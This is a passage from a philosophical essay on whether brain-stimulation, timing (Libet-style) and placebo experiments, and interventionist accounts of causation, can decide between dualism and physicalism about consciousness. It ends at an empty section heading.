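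Neuroscientists have traditionally treated the brainstem as a background condition for experience rather than its source. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that Devor and Baron object to this view. But the failure of either a background condition or a source of experience would cause unconsciousness, so the rat experiment fits both descriptions. So does the reverse experiment, in which researchers woke anaesthetized rats by stimulating the prefrontal cortex with a drug. Neither experiment shows which part of a rat's brain its experiences depend on most directly.

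Doctors can use the connection between brain and mind without settling this question. *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain* (Sanders, August 2026) reports on three patients who had lasting relief after doctors spent about a week mapping each one's brain to find where stimulation would help.

### Which explanations survive?

These experiments show that people can change experience by changing the brain. They are strong evidence against the hypothesis that sensations merely cause the brain states that accompany them, because a surgeon can produce a sensation by stimulating the brain. They are also evidence against the hypothesis that a third event causes both separately. If such an event normally produced both the activity in the visual cortex and the experience of a star, an electrode that produced only the activity should not have made the patient see one.

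Leibniz's version is harder to rule out, because God could have foreseen every operation and coin toss and arranged the patients' experiences to match. No experiment can exclude this, but the arrangement now has to include the surgeons' choices as well as the patients' brains.

The conclusion is also firmer for some mental states than for others. Surgeons have produced flashes, tingling, heat, anxiety and urges by stimulating the brain, but there is much less evidence that stimulation can produce deliberate decisions or abstract beliefs. Fox and colleagues found that stimulation had the fewest effects in the regions that seem most important for those. Someone who thinks that sensations come from the brain but that decisions start in the mind can accept nearly all of this evidence.

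Descartes was an interactionist, so he would have expected that an electrode could produce a desire, although Yong presents Desmurget's results as a challenge to dualists such as him. In the case of the man who wanted to lick his lips, an epiphenomenalist will say that the activity in his parietal cortex caused the desire. An identity theorist will say that the activity was the desire, and a non-reductive physicalist that it constituted the desire. An interactionist can agree that the activity caused the desire in this case, and add that the man's desires normally act on his brain in return. An idealist can say that electrodes and brains are ultimately made up of experience, and that one part of experience has affected another in a regular way. The evidence is equally compatible with the idea that the brain transmits experience rather than producing it.

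Mckilliam regards this neutrality as an advantage, one that the word "correlate" already had. "One thing makes a difference to another" means only that somebody could change the second by intervening on the first. Dualists and identity theorists can both say that about the brain and consciousness, so such experiments can't settle their disagreement.

### Miller's tower

Even if some form of physicalism is true and neural activity makes up the woman's pain, researchers would still have to find out which activity. Changing a region of the brain often changes experience even though the region is not part of what makes up that experience. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, finds evidence that altering any part of the brain, including the cerebellum at the back of the head, may alter experience. But Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there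 and everywhere?*, point out that people who lose nearly all of the cerebellum do not complain that they are less conscious, although it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Miller has been raising this problem since 2001. He compares a particular experience, such as the pain in the volunteer's forearm, to a standing Jenga tower, from which players pull wooden blocks one at a time until it falls. Each block represents some neural activity that correlates closely with the experience. Yellow blocks are prerequisites of the experience, blue blocks are its consequences and red blocks are the activity that makes it up, but in a real brain nobody can see which is which.

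Removing a block represents inhibiting that activity. If the tower falls, the block may have been red, or it may have been a yellow one on which the red blocks depended. If the tower stays up, the block may have been yellow or blue, or it may have been red but redundant because the other red blocks were enough without it. Miller imagines someone who safely removes five yellow blocks and brings the tower down with the sixth. The sixth block was necessary at that point, even though it was yellow. The result may also depend on the order in which the blocks are removed.

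This is a problem for the usual definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, which is a smallest set of neural events sufficient for an experience. We could find such a set by removing events until losing one more would end the experience. But the set may include events that only sustain the ones making up the experience, and it may leave out others that were part of it. The smallest set of events sufficient for the woman's pain could therefore differ from the set that makes up her pain.

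Stimulation alone doesn't distinguish red blocks from yellow ones, since stimulating a yellow block may activate the red ones. Miller's best hope is to combine stimulation with inhibition, in a method he calls reverse Jenga. Researchers would inhibit every correlate of the pain, while leaving the background conditions alone, and then switch the correlates on one by one. A yellow block could no longer cause pain by activating the red blocks, because those would be inhibited. If switching on a single correlate brought the pain back, that correlate would probably be red.

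The experiment would need something like optogenetics, in which scientists alter neurons genetically so that light can turn them on or off. They use it in animals, but a harmless version for people is a long way off. Even a perfect version would miss some red blocks, because once the pain had returned, switching on a redundant red block would have no more effect on it than switching on a blue one. Miller also admits that isolating activity so severely might change what it does, so that events that normally only lead up to a pain come to constitute one. The volunteer would also have to report the pain, and the correlates that the researchers have inhibited may include some of the activity she needs to do so.

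Reverse Jenga could show that N brings back the pain without help from the other correlates, but not that N makes up the pain. An epiphenomenalist would expect the same result if N were the pain's immediate cause. Miller's colours hide this further limit, because we can call blocks red only if we assume that some neural activity makes up the experience.

### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed a test that seems not to need this assumption. He noticed that biologists experiment in two directions to find out whether something is a working part of a mechanism. To study spatial memory, for example, they put rats in a familiar maze and find that the hippocampus becomes active. They also inhibit the hippocampus and find that the rats get lost. Craver calls this mutual manipulability. If researchers can change the whole by changing the part, and vice versa, they have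 good reason to think that the part belongs to the mechanism and is not merely a cause or an effect of what the mechanism does.

Mckilliam explains the idea with a car. Interfering with the starter motor can stop the wheels from turning, but once the engine is running, pressing the accelerator does not affect the starter motor, so it is only a cause. The rev counter responds to the accelerator, but moving its needle by hand does not make the car go faster, so it is only an effect. A turbocharger responds to the accelerator, and disabling it reduces the engine's power, so it is part of how this car works, even though other cars work without one. Mckilliam thinks that the prefrontal cortex may be like a turbocharger, and so part of the mechanism of consciousness in people who have one, even if people can be conscious without one.

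The same reasoning distinguishes some causes of an experience from its components. Changing a picture of a face changes what someone sees. But when each eye is shown a different picture, the experience changes while the pictures stay the same. The pictures are therefore causes of the experience and not parts of it. In contrast, changing activity in the fusiform gyrus changes the experience, and that activity also changes when the experience does.

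Mckilliam treats mutual manipulability as a fallible guide. The fatty sheath around a nerve fibre is part of the fibre and speeds up its signals, but it fails the test because sending a signal has no detectable effect on the sheath's ability to insulate. Other things pass when they should fail. A candle flame uses up oxygen, and removing the oxygen puts out the flame, but nobody thinks the oxygen in the room is part of the candle. Brain areas involved in reporting are a particular problem. Whenever the volunteer presses her button to report pain, the part of her motor cortex that controls her hand becomes active, and inhibiting it would stop the reports, so it would seem to pass both tests. To rule it out, researchers must already know that it serves the report and not the pain.

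N could pass Craver's test for being part of the mechanism of pain even if it only caused the pain and made up no part of it. The coin-toss experiment changes N and finds a change in the pain. For the other direction, the researchers could turn up the probe until it hurts on 800 trials out of 1,000, and they would find N on about 800 of them. But suppose that epiphenomenalism is true, so that the heat causes N, N causes the pain, and the pain causes nothing. Switching N on would still hurt, and turning up the heat would still give more of both, because the heat would change the pain by first changing N.

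Interactionism predicts the same results, since on that view N and the pain can each affect the other. Craver's defenders can exclude the oxygen around a candle by requiring that a component be physically part of the whole, and the hippocampus is obviously part of the rat. N is obviously part of the woman's brain, but dualists and physicalists disagree about whether it is part of her pain, so applying the requirement there means already having taken a side. Mutual manipulability can help to show which neural events belong to the mechanism behind her pain, but a dualist can accept that the whole mechanism causes the pain.

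## Can timing show whether the brain or the mind comes first?

In general, a cause seems to come before its effect, while a thing exists at the same time as whatever makes it up. Someone strikes a match before it lights, but the water in a glass is there as soon as its H2O molecules are. Precise enough timing might therefore distinguish explanations that brain stimulation can't. If N causes the woman's pain, N should begin slightly before the pain. If the pain causes N, the pain should begin first. If N is the pain, or makes it up, the two should begin at exactly the same moment. Kriegel considers a time lag one of the two main signs that a connection is causal rather than constitutive.

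No existing instrument is precise enough to run this test on a pain and its neural correlate. The best-known timing experiments concern intentions instead. Researchers compare the time at which brain activity starts to build up towards a movement with the time at which people say they first wanted to move.

### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow negative shift in voltage, later known as the readiness potential, appears at the scalp up to a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wondered when the conscious wish to move appears. Libet (1999) later wrote that, on the traditional view of the will, the wish should come before the readiness potential or at its onset, and so command the brain to act.

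Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reported an experiment with six college students, one of whom produced few usable recordings. Each student watched a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand on a clock. After the spot's first turn, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers encouraged them to let the urge come by itself, without planning. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. A few seconds after moving, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In other series of trials, they reported when they became aware of actually moving.

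The readiness potential is too faint to pick out reliably on a single trial, so the researchers averaged the recordings from each series of 40 movements.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins (12 series with some planning) | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins (20 series with no planning) | 535 ms |
| Student first wants to move, by his or her own report | 204 ms |
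| Student moves, by his or her own report | 86 ms |

In five more series without planning, the potential began only about 270 milliseconds before the movement. But in all 37 series, it began before the average time at which the student reported wanting to move.

To find out how accurately the students could read the clock, the researchers also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random times. On average, the students reported feeling a pulse 47 milliseconds before it occurred. If they made the same error in timing their wish to move, the wish actually appeared about 150 milliseconds before the movement, even longer after the readiness potential began.

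Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. They did not extend this conclusion to acts that follow conscious deliberation, and they thought a person might still have time to veto a movement after becoming aware of the urge.

Haggard and Libet later argued that if the intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have started the brain's preparations. Since it came afterwards, they concluded, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. *Volition and the Brain*, a review of the experiment, points out that this argument assumes causes precede their effects. On that assumption, a wish that appears 204 milliseconds before a movement can't have caused a potential that began 535 milliseconds before it. But coming later doesn't prove that the wish was an effect of the potential, and the wish could still have caused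 the movement.

### Predicting which button

Critics objected that a gap of a few hundred milliseconds might be an error in the students' reports, and that the early activity might be a general state of readiness rather than specific to the coming action. The experiment in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) addressed both objections by giving people a choice between two buttons, one for each hand. In an fMRI scanner, participants watched a letter that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose a button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They placed 88.6% of their decisions within the last second before the press.

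The researchers trained a computer program to recognize patterns of brain activity that went with left and right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the neural activity may have occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. A region towards the back of the brain also carried information about the choice before the participants were aware of having made it.

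An error in reading the letters could not account for a gap of that size. But the program's early predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight leaning towards one button, which the participant could still overcome, would be enough to explain that accuracy. The early activity may have influenced the decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the brain had already made it.

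### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

The readiness potential may not mark an early decision either. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it comes largely from random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, a person moves when the activity reaches a threshold. Over a short time Δt, the activity x changes by

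Δx = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

where I is a weak push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls the activity back down. The push raises the activity until it hovers around I/k, just below the threshold. After that, the exact moment of the movement depends mostly on when a random fluctuation happens to carry the activity over the threshold.

Averaging can make such fluctuations look like a plan. Suppose a café puts its tables outside whenever the temperature reaches 25 degrees. If we averaged the temperatures for the hours before each opening, we would find a steady rise, because we had chosen only moments that ended at 25 degrees. We would be wrong to infer that the staff had started putting the tables out when the rise began. Researchers make a similar selection when they line up their recordings by the moment of movement.

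Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving in a version of Libet's task. With those settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential, even though the researchers had not used that shape to choose the settings.

They then tested a further prediction by interrupting participants with clicks at random moments and having them press a button as fast as possible after each click. If brain activity drifts up and down all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already close to the threshold. The researchers found that the voltage was more negative before the clicks that produced the fastest responses than before those that produced the slowest. The participants could not have been preparing for the clicks, because they had no way to predict them.

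In this model, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The participants reported feeling the urge an average of 152 milliseconds before they moved, so the commitment and the urge may occur at about the same time.

Libet and colleagues considered a threshold model in 1983 but argued that some event would still have to start the build-up, and that this event would come before the conscious intention. But if the build-up results from averaging, it needs no special starting event. In *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) add that the average often rises so gradually at first that there may be no principled way to say when it begins. They still consider the matter open, because the signal on a single trial is about ten times weaker than the noise, which makes it hard to tell whether each movement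 has its own readiness potential.

### When does an intention begin?

The other half of Libet's comparison, the reported time of the intention, is also uncertain. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants. On average, brain activity began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention, but only six of the studies, with 53 participants in total, measured that gap. The true average could plausibly lie between 344 and 614 milliseconds. The reported intention came an average of 122 milliseconds before the movement, based on 33 studies.

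Libet's order of events therefore holds up in the available data, but the times people report depend partly on how researchers ask for them. Braun and colleagues describe experiments from 2017 and 2020 in which participants reported when they moved in one series of trials and when they intended to move in another. Participants who reported their movements first placed the intention clearly before the movement, as Libet's students had, while those who reported their intentions first gave nearly the same time for both. Perhaps people learn to separate the two only when the task requires it. Libet's students did both kinds of series, and their reported intentions came about 50 milliseconds earlier in sessions that began with reports of moving.

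People may also use the movement itself to work out when they intended to move. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) found no sign that moderate changes in bodily feedback affect the results. Other information about the movement could still influence people's memories.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, avoided this problem by asking about intentions before people acted. Their 51 participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Now and then, a beep sounded between words, and participants answered an on-screen question about whether they had been about to type the next one. The researchers used each participant's usual pauses to estimate when the interrupted word would have come. Participants became more likely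 to say yes as that time approached, and the chance of a yes reached 50% more than a second before it (1,081 milliseconds in one experiment and 1,295 in the other).

That is several times earlier than in Libet's experiment. The question may draw attention to an intention that the person would otherwise have noticed only later. In experiments like Libet's, the action may also distort people's memory and make the intention seem later than it was. The tasks also differ, since someone about to type "giraffe" has more to be aware of than someone about to flex a wrist.

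However, an earlier intention does not reverse the order of events, because activity resembling the readiness potential was already present before the beep. This activity was stronger when participants said they had been about to type, and there was modest evidence that it had already shifted towards the side of the brain that controls the hand they were about to use. The researchers did not select these moments by looking back from a movement, so that kind of selection can't fully explain the activity. Random fluctuations could still contribute, because people may be more likely to notice an intention when their activity happens to be near the threshold.

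In a sense, Libet's students had decided to move long before any of these signals, because they agreed to flex their wrists when they arrived at the laboratory. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that their conscious intention to move therefore came before the readiness potential, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came after it. Similarly, *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) holds that conditional intentions formed at the start of an experiment shape the later decisions.

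### What an early signal leaves open

These studies provide evidence about whether a reported intention starts the process that leads to an action or joins it after it has begun. They leave open how an intention relates to the brain state that accompanies it.

Let M now be a student's wish to flex her wrist, N the neural state that accompanies it, and E the brain activity half a second earlier. Suppose that E helps cause the movement. A physicalist will say that E causes N, and that N either is M or constitutes it. An epiphenomenalist will say that E causes N, and that N causes both M and the movement. An interactionist can say that E contributes to M, which then acts on the brain to move the wrist. All three can accept Libet's timings, just as they could accept that surgeons had produced an urge to move by stimulating the brain.

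The timings do count against a stronger form of interactionism, which holds that each decision to move begins in the mind and that no earlier brain activity contributes to it. But they are compatible with even this view if E is only noise, or if the relevant decision is the one the student made when she agreed to take part.

The opposite result would not have settled the question either. If the students had reported wanting to move a second before the readiness potential began, an interactionist might have concluded that the mind acts first. An identity theorist could have replied that the wish was activity somewhere else in the brain. Libet and colleagues point out that the readiness potential probably comes from a limited area, and that activity in other regions may begin earlier.

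### Timing a pain against its correlate

To answer the vertical question, researchers would have to time an experience against its own neural correlate. Kriegel gives two reasons to doubt that they could do this even with perfect brain scanners.

An experience correlates with more than one neural state. Suppose a woman's pain occurs at exactly noon, together with a neural state N2, and that another state, N1, always occurs ten milliseconds earlier and leads to N2. Her pain then correlates equally well with both. An identity theorist will say that N2 is the true correlate and makes up the pain, while a dualist will say that N1 is the true correlate and causes it. They can agree on the time of every event and still disagree about which neural state to compare with the pain. The same is true of the moment when a person first becomes conscious, since one neural state will come just before it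 and another will accompany it.

Researchers might try to settle this by blocking N2 while allowing N1 to occur. If the pain disappeared, that would show that N1 alone is not enough to cause it. But a dualist could then say that N2 causes the pain and that the pain begins slightly later than everyone had thought. To refute this, the researchers would need to know exactly when the pain began.

Kriegel also objects that nobody can get such a time without assuming an answer to the question. If a scanner registers N before the woman notices her pain, N may have come before the pain, or it may take longer to notice a pain than to detect N. Suppose she notices her pain 35 milliseconds after N occurs. The pain may have begun at the same time as N and taken her 35 milliseconds to notice, or it may have begun 10 milliseconds after N and taken her 25. Finding no gap wouldn't help either, because a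 slow scanner could hide a real one.

Engineers can measure a scanner's delay by giving it a signal whose time they know. To measure the delay of introspection in the same way, researchers would need to know independently when the pain began. They could instead measure how long signals take to travel from N to the brain state that underlies her noticing the pain. But they would still have to know whether her noticing is that brain state or an effect that follows it, which is the original question applied to a different mental state.

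Libet's pulses to the hand don't solve the problem, because they show how far the students' reports were from the time of the pulse, not when the students felt it. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of rotating-clock experiments, Libet himself held that the experience of a stimulus lags about half a second behind its detection, although the person seems to feel it at the time of the stimulus. He based this partly on finding that electrical stimulation of the cortex had to last at least half a second to produce a sensation. If he was right, people can misjudge when an experience occurs by far more than any likely lag between N and the pain.

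A single instrument that timed both events would avoid the problem of unequal delays. The philosopher Paul Churchland has suggested that people with a better scientific education could learn to introspect their experiences in neural terms. Kriegel assumes this is false, and that introspection reveals pains but not neurons. He does not claim to have proved the test impossible, and concedes that future scientists may find a method nobody has imagined.

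### Looking for a mechanism

The other sign of causation Kriegel considers is a mechanism. A struck match lights through a series of chemical reactions, but there is no such series between H2O molecules and the water they make up. Perhaps researchers should look for intermediate steps between N and the pain. If they found some, N would probably be a cause of the pain, but if they searched thoroughly and found none, N would probably make up the pain.

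Some causal connections have no intermediate steps. If we keep asking how one event causes another, we should eventually reach the basic laws of physics, which no finer mechanism explains. Chalmers, a dualist, treats experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like the charm or spin of a particle, so the laws that link it to physical events are basic too. On his view, as on a physicalist's, researchers who look for steps between the underlying physical events and the pain will find none.

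Finding a step between N and the pain would not settle the matter either, because physicalists and dualists would disagree about that step just as they did about N. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that N leads to another neural event, which is followed by the pain. A physicalist could say that N was the wrong correlate and that the new event makes up the pain. A dualist could say that the new event causes the pain by a basic law.

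### Must a cause come before its effect?

The time-lag test also depends on the principle that causes precede their effects, which some philosophers reject. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a lead ball resting on a cushion. The ball keeps causing the hollow beneath it for as long as it lies there, so the cause and the effect exist at the same time. In 2003, Michael Huemer and Ben Kovitz defended the general view that causation is simultaneous and continuous. On their account, a match seems to light after someone strikes it because the whole process takes time, not because each cause in the process finishes before its effect begins.

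If causes can be simultaneous with their effects, N could cause the pain without delay. Researchers with a perfect clock would then find no gap, whether N caused the pain or was identical to it. A real gap, by contrast, would prove that the pain was not N, because nothing can begin before itself. An identity theorist could still maintain that the pain was some other brain state that began when the pain did.

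## Could any experiment show that a mental state has effects of its own?

Surgeons can change what patients experience by changing their brains. In other experiments, causation seems to run the other way. A researcher changes what people expect, imagine or notice, and their bodies respond. Identity theorists can accept that these mental changes cause the bodily responses, since they hold that mental states are brain states. But if a pain is distinct from N, the brain state that accompanies it, an experiment would have to show that the pain itself, and not only N, helps to produce a wince.

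### Changing the body by changing the mind

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that a patient believes is real. In 2021, Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues pooled brain scans of 603 healthy volunteers from 20 experiments that compared responses to equally strong painful stimuli with and without a placebo. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that placebos lowered people's pain ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The 2021 analysis found that activity in pain-related brain areas, including parts of the insula, also fell. The reductions were small but widespread, and larger in people who reported more pain relief.

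The earlier analysis also measured one pattern of brain activity that tracks painful stimulation. Placebos reduced it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a much smaller change than in the volunteers' reports. The pattern covers only part of the brain's response, so this difference doesn't show that a mental change occurred with hardly any physical change behind it. The 2021 analysis found changes elsewhere, such as increases in frontal and parietal areas that varied a lot between experiments.

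Placebos appear to relieve pain partly by releasing the body's own opioids. The drug naloxone blocks the receptors on which these opioids and morphine act. In 1978, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave it to patients who had just had wisdom teeth out. Naloxone worsened the pain of patients who had already felt better after a placebo. It made no difference to those whom the placebo had not helped, and the two groups ended up in equal pain. Later experiments found some placebo relief that naloxone does not block, so placebos must also work in other ways.

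Imagination can also affect the body. Bruno Laeng and Unni Sulutvedt reported in 2014 that people's pupils are smaller when they imagine a sunny sky than when they imagine a dark room. The light reaching their eyes is the same, and people can't normally shrink their pupils at will. In 1995, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and others had volunteers spend two hours a day imagining that they were playing a five-finger piano exercise. After five days they played it better, and the area of motor cortex that controls the finger muscles had grown, as it had in volunteers who practised on a real keyboard.

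Other experiments compare conscious with unconscious processing. In 1994, James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word on a screen, then showed participants its first few letters and asked them to complete them with any word except the one flashed. Participants who had seen the word clearly could avoid it. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, they gave it more often than expected by chance. Consciously seeing the word seems to have let them avoid it, which they otherwise couldn't do.

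None of these researchers changed a mental state without also changing a brain state. To raise a patient's hopes, a doctor has to say or do something that the patient hears or sees, and this changes the patient's brain. The piano study measured such a change directly. Research on neural correlates also finds that brain activity differs between seen and unseen words. Each experiment therefore compares two physical states as well as two mental ones, so an epiphenomenalist can attribute the whole effect to the brain state, as with the ultrasound machine that reduced swelling.

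Better experimental design doesn't obviously help. Medical researchers usually assign patients to groups at random, which makes the groups similar at the start. Baetu points out in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that they must also make sure the treatment changes only what they mean to test. If mental states supervene on brain states, a group that expects relief differs from the other group in both its mental states and its brain states, and either difference could explain the result.

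### What an intervention has to do

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave the standard account of what such an experiment would have to achieve. According to his theory, interventionism, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The change must be possible, but nobody has to be able to make it in practice.

The "right way" is an intervention. A variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions. In the coin-toss experiment, I is the coin, X is N and Y is the woman's pain:

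1. I causes X.
2. For some values of I, X no longer depends on its other causes (such as the C-fibres).
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that bypasses X (anything else that might hurt her).

Woodward uses interventions to define causes. Let V be the set of variables in a model, and let Z stand for all of them except X and Y. X is a direct cause of Y relative to V if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while further interventions hold Z fixed. In symbols, there must be two values of X, x and x′, and some setting z of the other variables, such that

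p(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ p(Y | do(X = x′), do(Z = z)).

X can also contribute to Y indirectly, through a chain of direct causes. In that case, researchers hold fixed only the variables not on the chain. X is a cause of Y without qualification if it is a direct or indirect cause relative to at least one suitable set of variables.

Holding other variables fixed matters because people often change two things at once. If a gardener gives some tomatoes extra water mixed with fertilizer and gets a better crop, nobody can tell whether the water or the fertilizer helped. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it affects the outcome along more than one path, as a thick finger may press two piano keys. The gardener can avoid this by giving some plants only the extra water. To test whether pain causes winces, researchers would similarly have to change the pain without changing the brain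 state.

### Baumgartner's argument

In 2007, the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued that interventionism offers a way to test whether mental states have physical effects. Michael Baumgartner replied in 2009 that it does the reverse. His 2010 paper *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* sets out the argument in detail.

Let M be the volunteer's pain, E a wince, and P the brain state on which M supervenes. Non-reductive physicalists accept that P causes E, since they think physical events have physical causes. They also hold that M and P are different properties, and that P realizes M without causing it or being caused by it. So P causes E by a path that does not go through M. By the third and fourth conditions, an intervention on M with respect to E must leave P unchanged. But M supervenes on P, so nothing can change M without changing P. No such intervention is possible,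 so by Woodward's definition, M does not cause E.

Baumgartner did not accept this conclusion. He thought scientists should decide whether mental states have physical effects, and that a theory that rules out such effects in advance is probably mistaken somewhere. Perhaps Woodward's definitions are too strict, or perhaps mental properties are reducible to physical ones. But the argument also has a consequence for evidence, which holds even if we relax the definitions.

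Suppose when the probe touches the volunteer's arm, her brain goes into one of four states. States p1 and p2 realize pain, and p3 and p4 realize its absence. The probability that she winces is 0.9 in p1 or p2, and 0.1 in p3 or p4. On one model, her brain state, P, causes the wince and her pain contributes nothing, while on the other, her pain causes it. The table shows the probability of a wince for every combination of brain state and pain.

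| Brain state | Pain? | If P causes E | If M causes E | Is the combination possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| p2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| p3 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| p4 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| p1 or p2 | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| p3 or p4 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |

The models differ only in the last two rows, which supervenience rules out. If researchers set her brain to p1, they also give her pain, and both models predict a wince nine times out of ten. They can give her pain only by putting her brain in p1 or p2, with the same result.

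Less direct experiments can't distinguish the two models either. Heating the probe, giving her a placebo or distracting her with music will change how often each brain state occurs. Call the probabilities of the four states q1, q2, q3 and q4. If P causes the wince, the overall probability of a wince is 0.9(q1 + q2) + 0.1(q3 + q4). If M causes it, the probability is 0.9 × p(pain) + 0.1 × p(no pain). But she is in pain exactly when her brain is in p1 or p2, so p(pain) is q1 + q2 and the two formulas always give the same number. Running more trials therefore wouldn't help. Numbing her face wouldn't help either, because it would prevent the wince on both models.

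Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, offer what they consider the strongest version of the argument. They need to assume only that M differs from P and supervenes on it, not that physical events have sufficient physical causes. For M to cause anything, an intervention on M would have to be possible. But whatever changes M also changes P by a separate path, and P is a cause of the same outcome, so no such intervention is possible. M therefore can't cause a wince or another mental state.

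This version is also a problem for dualists who believe that the laws of nature tie every experience to a brain state. Such a dualist can reply that under different laws pain and P could each occur without the other, so an intervention on pain alone is possible in principle. But nobody could perform the experiment in a world where the laws tie pain to P.

### Should the brain state be held fixed?

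The philosopher Markus Eronen suggested in 2012 that we leave the brain state, P, out of the model and consider only M and E, so that there is nothing else to hold fixed. Baumgartner explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) that this is not enough, because Woodward's conditions for an intervention cover every cause of E, whether or not it appears in the model.

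Relaxing that rule would lead to wrong conclusions in other cases. Suppose a model of a thunderstorm includes the electrical discharge, the flash and the thunder but omits the heating of the air. If we considered only the variables in the model, setting off a discharge would count as an intervention on the flash. Thunder would follow, and we would have to conclude that the flash caused it.

Woodward prefers to keep P in the model but let it change. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, holds that arguments like Baumgartner's rest on a mistake about what researchers should hold fixed. A confounder is a factor that could explain a result instead, as the fertilizer could for the tomatoes. According to Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, the state that realizes M is not a confounder. An intervention on M changes the realizer at the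 same time, in a way that fits the change in M.

Woodward's favourite comparison is with cholesterol. A person's total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol. Nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed, but that doesn't show that total cholesterol has no effect on the heart. Similarly, researchers testing a drug don't try to give it to patients while withholding the chemicals it is made of. Woodward therefore revises his definitions so that testing whether M causes E means holding other variables fixed, except those on which M or E supervenes. On the revised definition, the volunteer's pain does cause her wince, because giving her pain raises the probability of a wince from 0.1 to 0.9.

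The example supports Woodward on one point. Whatever we think about pain, holding everything else fixed can't be the right rule when one variable supervenes on another. If we apply the original definition strictly to a model that contains M, P and E, her wince has no cause in the model. We can't change M while holding P fixed, so M is not a direct cause. If we hold M fixed at "pain" and switch her brain from p1 to p2, the probability of a wince stays at 0.9, so P is not a direct cause either.

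Baumgartner accepts that the revised definitions allow mental states to have physical effects, but he denies that they provide any evidence for it. He argues that total cholesterol is nothing more than its two parts, so it couldn't have an effect that they lack. The researcher testing the drug likewise assumes that a single process leads from the drug to the patient's recovery, and that chemists can describe it in more detail than doctors need. Neither case involves two causes that have to be separated, and an identity theorist could say the same about pain. But non-reductive physicalists deny that pain is reducible to its physical base, and many also think it has causal powers of its own. If so, there may be two routes from the volunteer's brain to her wince, and ignoring one of them needs a justification.

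He also objects that the revised definitions make M a cause whenever a change in M is accompanied by a change in some effect of P. No experiment could lead someone who uses them to conclude that P alone causes these effects, although that model predicts exactly the same results. An epiphenomenalist therefore has no reason to accept the definitions. Baumgartner reports Woodward's reply that there is no real disagreement between the two models. Interventionists recognize no causal difference without a difference in what interventions would do, so both models describe a single causal structure, and we may as well draw the arrow from M. Baumgartner answers that we could just as easily adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible and leave it out, and we wouldn't have discovered anything about pain either way.

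Even under the revised definitions, pain has little independence. Suppose that P affects the motor cortex, which then makes her face move. If researchers held the motor cortex fixed, changing her pain would no longer change her face, so the pain's own arrow can lead only to the motor cortex. If they discovered an earlier step between P and the motor cortex, the arrow would have to end at that step instead. However finely they divide the process, the pain contributes separately only to the first physical event outside its base. After that, its influence is the same as P's, and it cannot move the body without going through the usual nerves.

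Baetu objects on methodological grounds. He argues that an experiment with two possible explanations is inconclusive, and that philosophers can't make it conclusive by declaring one of them inadmissible. He also doubts that the cholesterol example shows much. If "total cholesterol" is only a label for a sum, we learn nothing from it about how the body works. If it means that the blood carries all its cholesterol in those two forms, that is an empirical claim and needs evidence. The claim that mental states supervene on neural activity needs evidence too, and brain experiments don't provide enough, because they show only that neural activity makes a difference to mental states.

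I think Woodward's rule is best understood as good advice to experimenters. It gives a doctor reason to try reassuring patients, who will benefit equally whether the cause is their hope or the brain state that realizes it. But the rule can't show that hope has effects of its own, because researchers who follow it never try to separate the two.

Similar reasoning applies to Craver's mutual manipulability test. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) attributes the results of such experiments to fat-handed interventions, without supposing that a whole and its parts act on each other.

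### Which variables belong in the model?

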